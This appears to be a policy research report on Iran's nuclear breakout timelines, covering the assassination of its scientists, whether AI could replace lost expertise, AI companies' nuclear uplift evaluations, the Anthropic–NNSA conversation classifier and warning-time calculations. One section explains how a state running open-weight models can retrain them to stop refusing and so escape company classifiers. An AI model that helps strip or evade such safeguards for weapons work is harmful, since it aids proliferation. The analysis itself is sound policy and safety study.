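Most outside experts interviewed in June 2025 expected a shorter delay. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, said the replacements might come from "the next league down" but would "get the job done eventually". Podvig thought the material mattered more, since the rest is "reasonably well-known". Iranian officials claimed that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, and *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, describes the country's nuclear knowledge as institutional. Both would say this whatever the damage. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, was more candid, saying the deaths had "created a gap" that would take time to fill. Because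 he had every reason to minimize the loss, his admission is among the better evidence that the killings did real harm.

Deterrence is harder to judge because nobody can count the people who chose another career out of fear, but some scientists evidently were not deterred. Israeli experts said in Ynet's *Dead men walking* that a new generation had already taken over the dead scientists' jobs by August 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that in March 2026 Israel bombed a site near Tehran that it had found by following nuclear scientists who were traveling there secretly. If the Israeli account is true, the threats had not stopped the work.

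Killings can also make a government more determined. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) reports that after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%, more advanced centrifuges and less inspection unless sanctions were lifted. That law led to the cut in access that interrupted the inspectors' record of Iran's centrifuges. The killing was not the only cause, since Iran had been responding to sanctions with enrichment since 2019, but the law passed within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death. If the law owed even part of its support to the killing, then Israel, by killing one man, helped cause a lasting loss of information.

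Agahi prefers the approach the United States took after the Soviet collapse, when it helped pay for civilian research jobs so that weapons scientists wouldn't sell their skills abroad. That worked with governments that cooperated and scientists who needed the money. Iran's weapons specialists already have jobs, and the government that employs them wants to keep them.

### What German universities lost

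Nobody can run an experiment on weapons programs, but something close to one happened at German and Austrian universities. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares two shocks to their science departments: the Nazi government's dismissal of mostly Jewish scientists between 1933 and 1940, and the Allied bombing that destroyed buildings between 1942 and 1945. Both hit some departments very hard and missed others entirely, largely for reasons unrelated to a department's quality. Heidelberg, for example, lost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its physicists.

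Losing 10% of the staff lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10% of the buildings lowered it by 0.05, a quarter as much. (A standard deviation here measures how widely departments differ in what they publish.) The gap grew with time, as the 2012 draft of the paper shows in detail:

| | Dismissed scientists | Bombed buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run effect of a 10% loss | −0.21 standard deviations | −0.05 standard deviations |
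| Recovery | None by 1980 | Complete by 1961 |
| Papers lost in top journals | 9,576 (33.5%), 1933 to 1980 | 1,028 (5.7%), 1944 to 1980 |

Losing top scientists did the most damage. In the draft, Waldinger estimated that losing one scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run productivity by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for losing any scientist. The dismissed scientists' own papers in the top journals, 1,181 in all, made up only an eighth of the total loss. Much of the rest came from weaker hiring, because departments that had lost their best people recruited less able ones. Waldinger's related studies are consistent with this. According to Clarivate, established colleagues of the dismissed suffered no measurable harm, but younger scientists did.

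At first sight, this strongly supports Israel's approach, since it suggests that people are harder to replace than buildings. Israel reportedly has a list of about 100 surviving scientists. If they and the 14 killed were all of Iran's relevant experts, the killings removed 12% of them, a little less than the 15% of physicists whom the Nazis dismissed. Applying Waldinger's average rate gives a very rough estimate that scientific output would fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The true effect could be larger because the dead were leaders, or smaller because Iran has far more than 100 people to draw on.

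But a secret weapons program differs from a university in ways that mostly weaken the comparison. Waldinger measured discoveries good enough for the best journals. A first bomb needs competent work but no discoveries, so Fitzpatrick's "next league down" may be enough. Mathematicians in the 1940s could work almost anywhere, but enriching uranium requires a plant, so bombing probably hurts a weapons program much more than it hurt a university. Waldinger's most striking result, that the damage from losing scientists lasted until 1980, matters little to a government that wants a weapon within two years.

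Scientists are harder to replace in a secret program than at a university, because the program can't advertise and its leaders must choose from the few people they trust, a group that shrinks after every leak. Iran hanged the nuclear scientist Roozbeh Vadi in August 2025 for allegedly giving Israel information about colleagues.

Waldinger's study is good evidence that losing senior scientists does damage that new buildings don't repair, but it only weakly supports any specific estimate of the delay in months.

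### What AI would need to stand in for them

The men on the Israeli list had an average age of 60, so Iran would have had to replace most of them within about a decade anyway. But they would normally have spent their last working years handing over to younger colleagues. To make up for the missing handover, an AI system would need at least four things.

A model could help newcomers use surviving records by searching thousands of old documents, translating and summarizing them, and answering questions. When the Amad Plan closed, Alimohammadi and Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi both urged colleagues to document everything, and both were later assassinated. Israel took a large part of the archive from Tehran in 2018 and destroyed a copy in 2025. Other copies may exist, but they would mostly describe work more than twenty years old. If the institute is right that the newest knowledge was in a few people's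 heads, no model can recover it.

It would also need trained juniors, because somebody has to ask the questions and do the work. Iran has them, since ten of the eleven men held university posts and some had supervised dozens of theses. But that supply is now under strain. A senior Iranian official said in August 2025 that most surviving scientists no longer teach, and universities have replaced them with people who have no connection to the nuclear program, according to Iran International. AI could help most with this problem, because it is a fairly good substitute for lectures and textbooks.

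Working facilities are the third requirement. A junior engineer with an excellent AI tutor and no workshop learns the theory and nothing else.

Capable models are the easiest to get, since anyone can download good ones. But in the LabBench trial, agents often needed a hint to choose the right next experiment. This weakness matters particularly here because senior scientists routinely give such hints. A junior scientist working with a model may lack the same judgment, and the gap would then go unnoticed.

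### Which losses AI would leave unrepaired

| What a program loses with an expert | How much AI could replace | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation and modeling | Much of it | Real results to check the model against |
| Knowledge of the program's old records | Much of it, if the records survive | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Teaching | Some of it | Supervised practice |
| Judgment about failures | Some of it | Experience of this program's own equipment |
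| Management, authority and trust | Very little | A leader whom officials believe and staff will follow |

According to the institute's profiles, at least three of the eleven men were experts in computer simulation, where AI is strongest. At least six were senior managers, and planning software can't do parts of their job, such as calming a workforce that suspects an informant. If those profiles are typical, this crude count suggests that Israel removed more skills that AI can't replace than skills it can, though some of the men had both.

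Suppose the deaths cost a program six months of relearning. Half of that is reading, calculating and planning, which AI makes three times as fast, and the other half is practice. AI then turns six months into four. The killings would still have worked, only less well. These numbers are invented, and an optimist about AI could reasonably choose more generous ones. But even instant help with the desk work would leave three months in this example. (AI might also speed up the rest of the program, but it would have done that if everyone had lived.)

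AI could also change the practice because a model has no family to threaten, and copies of it survive if one computer is destroyed. A program that used AI to manage with fewer specialists would have fewer people whom Israel could kill or recruit, but those who remained would be more valuable targets.

The Associated Press, CNN, Reuters and the Institute for Science and International Security have published detailed accounts of the killings, and none contains evidence that Iran is using AI to replace its dead scientists. Iranian sources described two of the people reportedly killed in June 2025 as AI specialists, but the institute knows of no role in weapons work for the better documented of the two and could not confirm the other's identity. Iran would keep such a use of AI secret, so the lack of evidence proves little. For now, the idea that AI could make up for these losses is based on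 what AI does in civilian work.

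## What experts and AI companies say about AI help for state programs

AI companies and governments have begun testing whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Most of the published work concerns people with little training, but a threshold state already employs engineers who know how to enrich uranium. These tests therefore don't show whether a model would save such a state months or no time at all.

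### Uplift for a novice and for a state

Uplift is what AI adds to what someone could do without it, so measuring uplift requires knowing that baseline. A novice's baseline is low and easy to reproduce, so evaluators can compare novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet, as the biology trials did. For a state, the baseline includes its engineers, laboratories, old records, computers and suppliers, and an outside evaluator would have to guess at most of these.

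| | Test for a novice | Test for a state program |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | People with basic training | Experienced nuclear engineers |
| What they have without it | Internet searches | Colleagues, laboratories, secret records, suppliers |
| What counts as uplift | Completing a task they would otherwise fail | Finishing sooner, or with fewer failed attempts |
| Who could run the test | A company with volunteers | Probably only a government with cleared experts |

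Suppose a model raises the share of engineering problems a novice can solve from 10% to 60%, and the share a state engineer can solve from 85% to 90%. The novice's gain is ten times larger in percentage points, but the novice has no enrichment plant and can do little with the answers. The engineer now fails to solve a third fewer problems on a project that is already under way.

Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for the benefit to novices and "raising the ceiling" for the benefit to skilled users. The second term doesn't quite fit a threshold state either, because such a state mostly wants to use proven methods faster.

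### What the companies have tested

Anthropic makes a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons. According to R&D World, a CB-1 model could lower the barriers for someone with a basic technical background, and a CB-2 model could substitute for human experts in creating new threats. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic training. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the Claude Mythos 5.1 assessment, explains that Anthropic's newer assessments therefore focus on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers.

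A nuclear version of the second category would come close to what a forecaster needs. But judging by the critique, such tests seem hard to keep current even in biology, where less of the knowledge is classified. As far as the reviewers know, Anthropic last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May 2026. They want the company to develop new automated tests with outside groups and to run more evaluations with people.

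OpenAI directly tested the nuclear knowledge of its 2024 model o1. It recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics to question a version that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as reactor physics and detecting nuclear material, and another 87 that required "expert and tacit knowledge". On the first set, the finished version of o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20%.

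Multiple-choice questions test what a model knows, so they can't show whether its help would get engineers' broken machine running sooner. Any knowledge that an examiner can write down as answer options is also no longer entirely tacit. The results are old, too. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, is rated "High" for biological and chemical risk, according to Notebookcheck, but such ratings don't measure how much a model would help a nuclear engineer.

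The relevant finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also mainly about novices. According to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), the report found that several leading companies had restricted their models because they couldn't rule out that the models could help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

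### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented nuclear safeguard came from a partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the American nuclear stockpile. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous help from it. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and classified the list at a level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. The company was already running the classifier on a limited amount of traffic when it announced it on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

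The agency and the company validated the classifier on invented prompts to protect the agency's secrets and users' privacy. They used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

The classifier raised no false alarms, so all its errors were missed weapons queries. It missed 5.2% of the weapons queries, and those misses were 3.8% of all prompts, so weapons queries must have made up about 73% of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2). That leaves about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. Zero false alarms on 80 prompts is encouraging, but a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could do as well by luck.

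Far fewer than 73% of real conversations are dangerous. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean that the classifier flags about 100 innocent conversations for every genuine attempt. Anthropic ran into this problem when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were deliberately making worrying requests and didn't know it was running.

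None of this measures uplift, because the classifier identifies what a conversation is about, and a conversation can be about weapons without helping anyone build one. When Anthropic announced the classifier, it gave no figure for how much Claude had helped the red-teamers, which is the result a forecaster would most want.

The American government could get such a figure, though it would almost certainly be secret. Its weapons laboratories could give two matched teams of cleared engineers a problem from their archives, let only one team use AI, and compare how long they took.

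### Why the industry studied facilities instead of weapons

Secrecy also shaped the work of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers. In 2025 it held workshops with VCDNP, the Vienna disarmament center, on how AI might help malicious actors in the nuclear field. The forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* reports that experts warned at the start that progress was difficult without deep nuclear expertise and highly classified information. To avoid this problem, the forum instead studied the physical and cyber security of civilian nuclear facilities and materials. The experts named theft of material that could be used in a weapon and sabotage that causes serious harm to people and the environment as the most severe outcomes.

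The forum also based its choice on its view that a malicious actor's main bottleneck is getting nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge. It therefore thinks that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do. This is sensible advice for stopping actors who would have to steal the material, but it has little bearing on a threshold state, which owns the sites.

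American law may make testing even harder. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* discusses whether AI models could conflict with the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government classify nuclear weapons information even when a private person has worked it out from public sources. The government did so in 1976, after a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper. A company that pushed its model to answer weapons questions well enough to measure uplift might produce information that could be classified under the same law.

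If Phillips, as a student, could produce his design from public documents half a century ago, a state probably doesn't need AI to produce a basic design on paper. But nobody built the weapon, so his case doesn't show how much help a state might need with the engineering.

### Is the bottleneck material or expertise?

In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists already knew the bomb had no essential "secret" that could stop its spread if well kept. Parts of the design were complex, but the scientists had no reason to think a determined state would fail. Efforts to stop proliferation have therefore concentrated on keeping states from amassing weapons-usable material. Panda's essay looks for lessons about governing AI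 and doesn't estimate how much AI would help a weapons program. Still, if he is right, a model with extensive knowledge of physics offers a state little that it couldn't get anyway.

Bajema and Zarka also consider material the main barrier. They surveyed specialists, 20 to 42 of whom answered each nuclear question. Most respondents shared Bajema and Zarka's view that AI could help with simulation and modeling. Respondents saw some potential in using it to troubleshoot enrichment, though data and complexity limit this, and were skeptical about the most specialized parts of a weapon. A majority came from the United States and allied countries, so they probably know threshold programs mostly from the outside.

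The specialists also answered before September 2025. Bajema and Zarka write that AI's role could "expand dramatically" if models master the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology. Today's models are much closer to that than the ones the specialists had in mind.

Shaw and colleagues report that several experts interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative were more worried, with serious concerns about AI and advanced manufacturing making secret enrichment easier. AI might make tacit knowledge more accessible or help researchers recognize dead ends sooner. One interviewee stressed that a weapon takes much less enrichment than a power program. Fueling a large reactor for a year requires about 100,000 units of enrichment work or more. By Lincy and Milhollin's figures, the uranium for one weapon requires about 4,000, so a plant with a twenty-fifth of the capacity could produce it in a year.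 But the interviewees also emphasized that creating and maintaining a whole weapons enterprise is difficult.

These positions are closer than they look, because "material is the bottleneck" means something different for a state than for a thief. A thief has to get past locks and guards, while a state has to design, build and run a plant, and AI can speed up some of that work. Someone can therefore agree with Panda that material matters most and still expect AI to help a state produce it sooner.

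Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, also think AI could eventually help technically advanced states get past bottlenecks in weaponization. The research they cite for this is the simulation Herzog co-wrote with Allison, so their paper doesn't add a second, independent finding. They think most of the risk lies between human extinction and the "bomb in a cave", their phrase for the fear that terrorists or a technically weak state could use AI to overcome the barriers to building a nuclear weapon.

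Much of this literature comes from one circle of connected researchers. Shaw, who led the Nuclear Threat Initiative study, is a scholar at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. Potter directs the center, and Herzog and Bajema work there. The center helped found VCDNP, which published Bajema and Zarka's study and hosted the Frontier Model Forum's workshops. Their shared view that AI will help capable states more than novices is plausible, but it would be more convincing if unconnected groups had reached it too.

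Many other specialists focus on the dangers of AI in countries that already have nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior American arms control official, writes about how AI could affect crises between such countries. Ford worries most about AI in conventional war, where fast automated targeting might hit something the other side needs to control its nuclear forces. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 likewise saw AI in weapons research as less risky than AI that advises leaders on whether to launch. That ranking makes sense for existing arsenals, but it has meant less attention to how AI could help countries build new ones.

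### Asilomar and the treaty conference

On April 8 and 9, 2026, the James Martin Center brought more than 100 people from universities, governments, US national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar, the California conference site where biologists met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organizers think that AI companies are likely to notice new capabilities first, that weapons experts can judge which ones are dangerous, and that the two groups have no regular place to meet.

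In June the organizers published seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Several concern the use of existing weapons, including one that would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. The fourth, which matters most for proliferation, calls on developers to assess new capabilities before release, consider whether they lower practical barriers to getting a weapon, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. It isn't limited to help for novices, so it goes further than most of the tests companies have published. The sixth would pair limits on dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce states' incentives to seek them.

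The principles contain no test, threshold or penalty. The organizers adopted them in their own name after the discussions, so they don't bind the companies that attended. According to Shaw, Herzog and Potter, several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed continuing the process. The center plans a second conference for April 2027.

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still have no common position on AI and proliferation. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, negotiators removed the language on AI from the draft final document. The deletion changed no country's obligations, because the conference failed to reach consensus on any document. Herzog and colleagues note that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and nuclear weapons in December 2025, but it covers command and control, not the spread of weapons to new states.

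### Safeguards against a state that runs its own models

Refusals and classifiers work while a company runs the model. The company can train it to refuse certain requests, review flagged conversations and close accounts. When a state runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no company sees the conversations, and the state's engineers can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026. Denying a state access to closed models would therefore set it back about three months in AI progress, which may make very little difference. In the earlier example of a 12-month program, AI sped up a quarter of the work fivefold and cut the total to 9.6 months. A slightly older model that sped up the same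 work fourfold would cut the total to 9.75 months, a difference of four or five days.

The gap between open and closed models may be wider for weapons work. Raschka compared general benchmark scores, which might not reflect skill at nuclear engineering. Companies also withhold some of their strongest models. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. A state without access to such a model might have to wait more than three months for an open equivalent.

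A classifier has limits even on a company's own service. Much of the help a weapons program could use is ordinary engineering and planning, and Anthropic designed its classifier to allow legitimate nuclear research and teaching. A stricter one would catch more, but it would also block students and reactor engineers. Companies are also under pressure to block fewer harmless questions. According to R&D World, Anthropic says its updated biology safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless elementary questions than the previous version.

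Leaving dangerous information out of the training data is one safeguard that stays with a model after someone downloads it. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising but says its effectiveness is still an open research question. It would probably be least effective against a state, whose own experts and records could supply some of what the developers left out.

Safeguards on closed models still have some value against states. They push a weapons program toward running its own AI systems, which requires computing power and specialists that may be hard to get under sanctions. A weapons engineer who carelessly used an AI company's service might also reveal the program.

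Governments may try to interfere with the AI itself. Ford expects rival powers to deny each other the inputs for AI development, and perhaps to corrupt each other's training data or undermine confidence in the results. He has military competition in mind, but the same tactics could work against a threshold state. If its engineers suspected tampering, they would have to check their model's answers much more carefully, which would use up some of the time that AI had saved.

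## Warning time: whether a breakout can be detected and stopped

Warning time is the time between detecting a move toward a weapon and the point after which nobody can stop it. Other governments can stop a breakout only if this condition holds:

Time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to the point of no return

The breakout timeline starts on the day the state's leaders decide to build a weapon. Warning time is the part of it that remains after other governments detect the effort, and they have to decide and act within it. Even a slow program gives little warning if it is detected late, and a government with months of warning can use them up arguing about the evidence.

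### Where the point of no return lies

*Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (Einhorn 2014), a Brookings paper on what a nuclear deal should require, treated producing enough weapons-grade material for one weapon as the point of no return, because the uranium for a weapon is easy to move, unlike a large, fixed enrichment plant.

The point could also come earlier, when the state hides its material. If a state moves its 60% uranium to a secret location, other governments lose their best target before the state has made any weapons-grade uranium. Iran may already have passed this point, because nobody outside the country has verified where its 60% uranium is.

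The latest possible deadline for stopping a breakout is the completion of a device. The Arms Control Association points out that others still have time to intervene after a state has the material for one, but they would have to find either the material or the people working on it.

Warning time depends heavily on whether the point of no return is producing the material or building the device. In May 2025 Iran needed about a week to produce the material for one weapon and perhaps three to six months to build a device. The world therefore had almost no warning time by the first measure, but months by the second. Some years earlier, according to Crisis Group, an unnamed senior US diplomat had warned that Iran's breakout time would soon "approach the margin of error", because inspectors came in person only about once a week and Iran was "not good about keeping cameras on". Planners who could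 bomb a plant but could not find hidden uranium had good reason to use the earlier point.

### How quickly inspectors should notice

The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary lists how soon inspectors should detect the diversion of one significant quantity of each type of nuclear material. The agency based these goals on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon.

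| Material | Detection goal | Estimated time to metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium | 1 month | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from most other forms |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 3 months | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 1 year | 3 to 12 months |

The estimates assume a state that has built all the facilities it needs, tested its processes, and made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Each goal is at least as long as the longest time in the corresponding estimate, so meeting the goals would not guarantee any warning against such a state. Inspectors could meet their one-month goal for highly enriched uranium and still arrive after the metal parts were finished.

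Few states are that well prepared. If Iran needed three to six months to build a device in mid-2025, detection within one month would have left two to five months to respond. The detection goals also help deter breakout, because a state can't count on going unnoticed. The IAEA now plans inspections for each state individually, though its 2022 glossary keeps the same estimates for the conversion to metal.

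### Why negotiators aimed for one year

*What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the one-year standard to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as President Obama's coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. Samore said that the White House would probably accept a year's notice and that this would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility."

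The breakout time that a deal with Iran should guarantee was still undecided in spring 2014. Secretary of State John Kerry told the Senate in April that the administration wanted more than a year but might accept six to 12 months, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). The article calls the measure arbitrary and political. By early 2015, British Foreign Secretary Philip Hammond was calling one year the negotiators' "key red line".

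Einhorn gives the best argument for a breakout time of about one year. Governments would probably try diplomacy and sanctions before force, and the legitimacy of any later attack would depend on their having done so. Those steps could take many months. But Einhorn also writes that there is no definite answer to how long is enough. A shorter time might be enough if inspectors were very likely to notice a breakout early and Iran expected severe punishment. One year was therefore a political judgment about how much time would be enough, and also a limit Iran might accept.

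Critics thought a year's warning was too short to stop a breakout. *The Iran Time Bomb*, a Washington Post op-ed by Hayden (a former CIA director), Heinonen (a former IAEA head of safeguards) and Takeyh, argues that American agencies might need months to confirm a violation. The IAEA would then negotiate with Iran over access, which could take months more, and the Security Council would need at least a few months to agree on a response. New sanctions could begin to hurt only after that. Emily Landau, an Israeli arms control expert, made a similar argument in The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. Mosaic's *Iran Negotiations Will Fail Even If They Succeed* (2014) quotes her as expecting "problems of interpretation, and other political constraints at every turn".

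### A breakout at inspected sites under the 2015 deal

The deal's limits would have kept Iran's breakout time at one year until about 2026, according to CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*. The table applies the warning-time condition to that one-year breakout time, with enough weapons-grade material as the point of no return. The times for each stage are illustrative. The slower route allows two months for American agencies to confirm the violation, three for the IAEA's talks with Iran, three for the Security Council, and six for sanctions to work.

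| | Force | Diplomacy and sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Decide | 2 months | 8 months |
| Act | 0.5 months | 6 months |
| Total | 3 months | 14.5 months |
| Time to enough material | 12 months | 12 months |
| Result | 9 months to spare | 2.5 months too late |

By these estimates, a year is plenty of time for an attack but too little for sanctions to work. Chin and Lincy reached the same conclusion and argued that a one-year standard had to rest on the threat of force, though many of its supporters did not see it that way. They cite the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who thought it "illusory" that sanctions could within a year change a state's decision to break out.

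There would have been enough time for a military attack even if Iran had brought its spare centrifuges into operation, a possibility that Kerry's figure left out, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). If those centrifuges had cut the breakout time to eight months, an attack would still have had five months to spare.

Faster weaponization would have made no difference in this case, because the point of no return was when Iran had the enriched material. Even with a finished device as the end point, it would have made little difference if Iran had worked on the device while enriching, as US intelligence expected.

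Einhorn's main reply to the critics is that the purpose was deterrence, since Iran would have to allow for an attack soon after detection and could never be sure how long it had. Hayden and colleagues doubted the threat of attack because the United States had never used force in response to a violation of an arms-control agreement. The United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, though it had left the nuclear agreement with Iran seven years earlier.

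### Sneak-out

The one-year figure covered only plants and material that Iran had declared. In a sneak-out, a state uses secret sites, accepting a slower program in exchange for later detection. If a sneak-out takes 18 months and outsiders notice it in the sixteenth month, they have about two months of warning, compared with eleven and a half for a 12-month breakout that inspectors notice within two weeks.

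Outsiders have sometimes found secret enrichment plants early. Einhorn recounts that an Iranian dissident group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002, and that the United States, Britain and France revealed Fordow in September 2009. Iran was still building both at the time. (Nobody can count the plants that outsiders never found, so two successes don't establish a detection rate.)

Work on the weapon itself is harder to detect than enrichment. An enrichment plant processes nuclear material, which inspectors can measure, and it needs buildings, power and a supply of uranium. Much of weaponization is calculation, machining and tests without nuclear material, and some of it looks like ordinary military or industrial research. The IAEA has no routine mandate to look for such work. The Arms Control Association adds that outsiders would also find it harder to judge how far the work had progressed.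 For example, the Amad Plan ended in 2003, but the IAEA did not publish its detailed account of the plan until 2011.

But weaponization can be detected. The reports of Iranian modeling and explosives research in 2024 and early 2025 came from intelligence services, which evidently had good sources inside the country. A government that relies on spies can lose them at any time, though, and will struggle to convince others without revealing how it knows.

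Enrichment is also a less useful warning sign when a state already has highly enriched uranium. The plant for the last step can be fairly small, and Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Detecting and Blocking Iran’s Nuclear Breakout* warns that Western intelligence agencies would struggle to detect it. The article puts the time from decision to weapon at no more than six months.

### Iran after June 2025

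Outsiders may no longer be able to monitor some of Iran's uranium. If so, their first sign of a breakout may be work on the device, so weaponization time would make up most of the warning time. Anything that sped up weaponization, including AI, would then matter more than it did under the 2015 deal.

The table tests that claim, treating a finished device as the point of no return. It uses the material production times from the earlier fast and middle cases for Iran, about 1.5 and 5.5 months. It sets weaponization at 4.5 months, the middle of the American estimate from before the strikes, and the last half month of that work needs the weapons-grade material. The dates when outsiders notice and the month that AI saves on the rest of the device work are assumptions.

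| | Device work starts after enrichment | Device work runs alongside recovery and enrichment | Most device work is done before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material ready | Month 1.5 | Month 5.5 | Month 1.5 |
| Device finished | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 2 |
| Outsiders notice | Month 2.5 | Month 2 | Too late |
| Warning time | 3.5 months | 4 months | None |
| Warning time if AI saves a month | 2.5 months | 4 months | None |

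The claim holds when Iran enriches in secret and starts on the device afterward. All the warning then comes from weaponization, so the month that AI saves is a month of warning lost. If other governments need two months to decide and half a month to act, as in the earlier example, their margin shrinks from one month to zero.

It fails when the two kinds of work overlap, because the uranium then determines how long the breakout takes. The first sign might be activity at the Isfahan tunnels, which satellites can see. Iran may be closer to this case if it does both at once, as governments in a hurry normally do.

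When most of the device work comes before the decision, there is no warning time for AI to shorten. But AI could make this case more likely by letting a small group of scientists do more of the modeling and planning without a formal order, which would leave less to do once the state's leaders decided. If a state moved from the first case to this one, other governments would lose three and a half months of warning, much more than the one month in the table. So AI may affect warning time more by changing when a state does the work than by speeding it up.

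The claim also treats weaponization time as warning time, but outsiders can use that time only if they detect the work and can reach it. An attacker that doesn't know where the work is happening gains little from having three months of warning instead of three weeks.

The war has also changed the other stages. The United States and Israel are already fighting Iran, so a decision to strike might take days. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to hit Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). But acting may have become harder. In July, Ynet reported that Iran had moved ground forces to protect a fortified nuclear site against a possible Israeli commando raid. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that by late August the war was draining American military stocks.

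Western officials now think Iran is more likely to pursue a weapon in secret than it was before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Threat Of Iran Pursuing Nuclear Weapons Higher Now Than Before War*. This is a second-hand report of a judgment about intentions, but it fits Iran's incentives. Its known plants are wrecked, and it has learned that its enemies will bomb any it rebuilds openly.

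### Whether a few weeks matter

Governments have often taken years to respond to nuclear programs, so shortening the timeline by a few weeks might not change what they do. Crisis Group argued during the Iran negotiations that there was "little practical difference between six, 12 or 24 months of breakout time", because the United States could launch air strikes within days. It added that Iran had not rushed to build a bomb even though its breakout time had been under six months for four years.

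The record supports much of this.

| What outsiders learned | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz plant, August 2002 | IAEA board finds non-compliance, September 2005 | 3 years |
| Natanz plant, August 2002 | Board refers Iran to the Security Council, February 2006 | 3.5 years |
| Iran's breakout time down to about a week, March 2022 | Israel attacks, June 2025 | More than 3 years |
| Inspectors lose access, June 2025 | Board refers Iran to the Security Council again, September 2026 | 15 months |
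| Syria's hidden reactor, 2007 | Israel bombs it, September 2007 | Months |

Referral is rare. The agency had reported only six states for non-compliance by 2022 (VCDNP, 2022). Referral also doesn't guarantee prompt access for inspectors. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that seven weeks after the vote in September 2026, Grossi was still urging Iran at a Security Council meeting to grant immediate access.

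The third row is the strongest evidence against the view that breakout time drives decisions. In June 2022, *Iran’s Breakout Timeline Has Reached Zero* (Brookes, Phillips and Hermanson, 2022) urged the United States and its allies to prepare for a nuclear-armed Iran. No one attacked Iran until three years later, when Israel did so about four months after intelligence services had reportedly found Iranian scientists working on a faster route to a device. That timing suggests evidence of weaponization may have mattered more than another change in breakout time, though Israel had other reasons to attack when it did.

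Law can also slow decisions. Air University's *Re-evaluating Decision Timelines and the 'Imminent Threat' Standard*, a research question from the US Air Force, asks whether the traditional rule for preemptive self-defense still works. The rule requires an imminent threat. Governments used to recognize one by watching armies mobilize, but a breakout may produce no comparable warning sign. The question's premise is that some states could assemble a deliverable weapon within weeks or days, much faster than most estimates for Iran.

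Defenders of careful timelines can reply that most of these delays were tolerable. Nobody thought Iran was rushing to build a bomb in 2003 or 2022, so governments had little reason to hurry. Syria shows that at least one government can act within months when it believes it must. A government's slow response to a distant danger is weak evidence of how it would respond to an immediate one.

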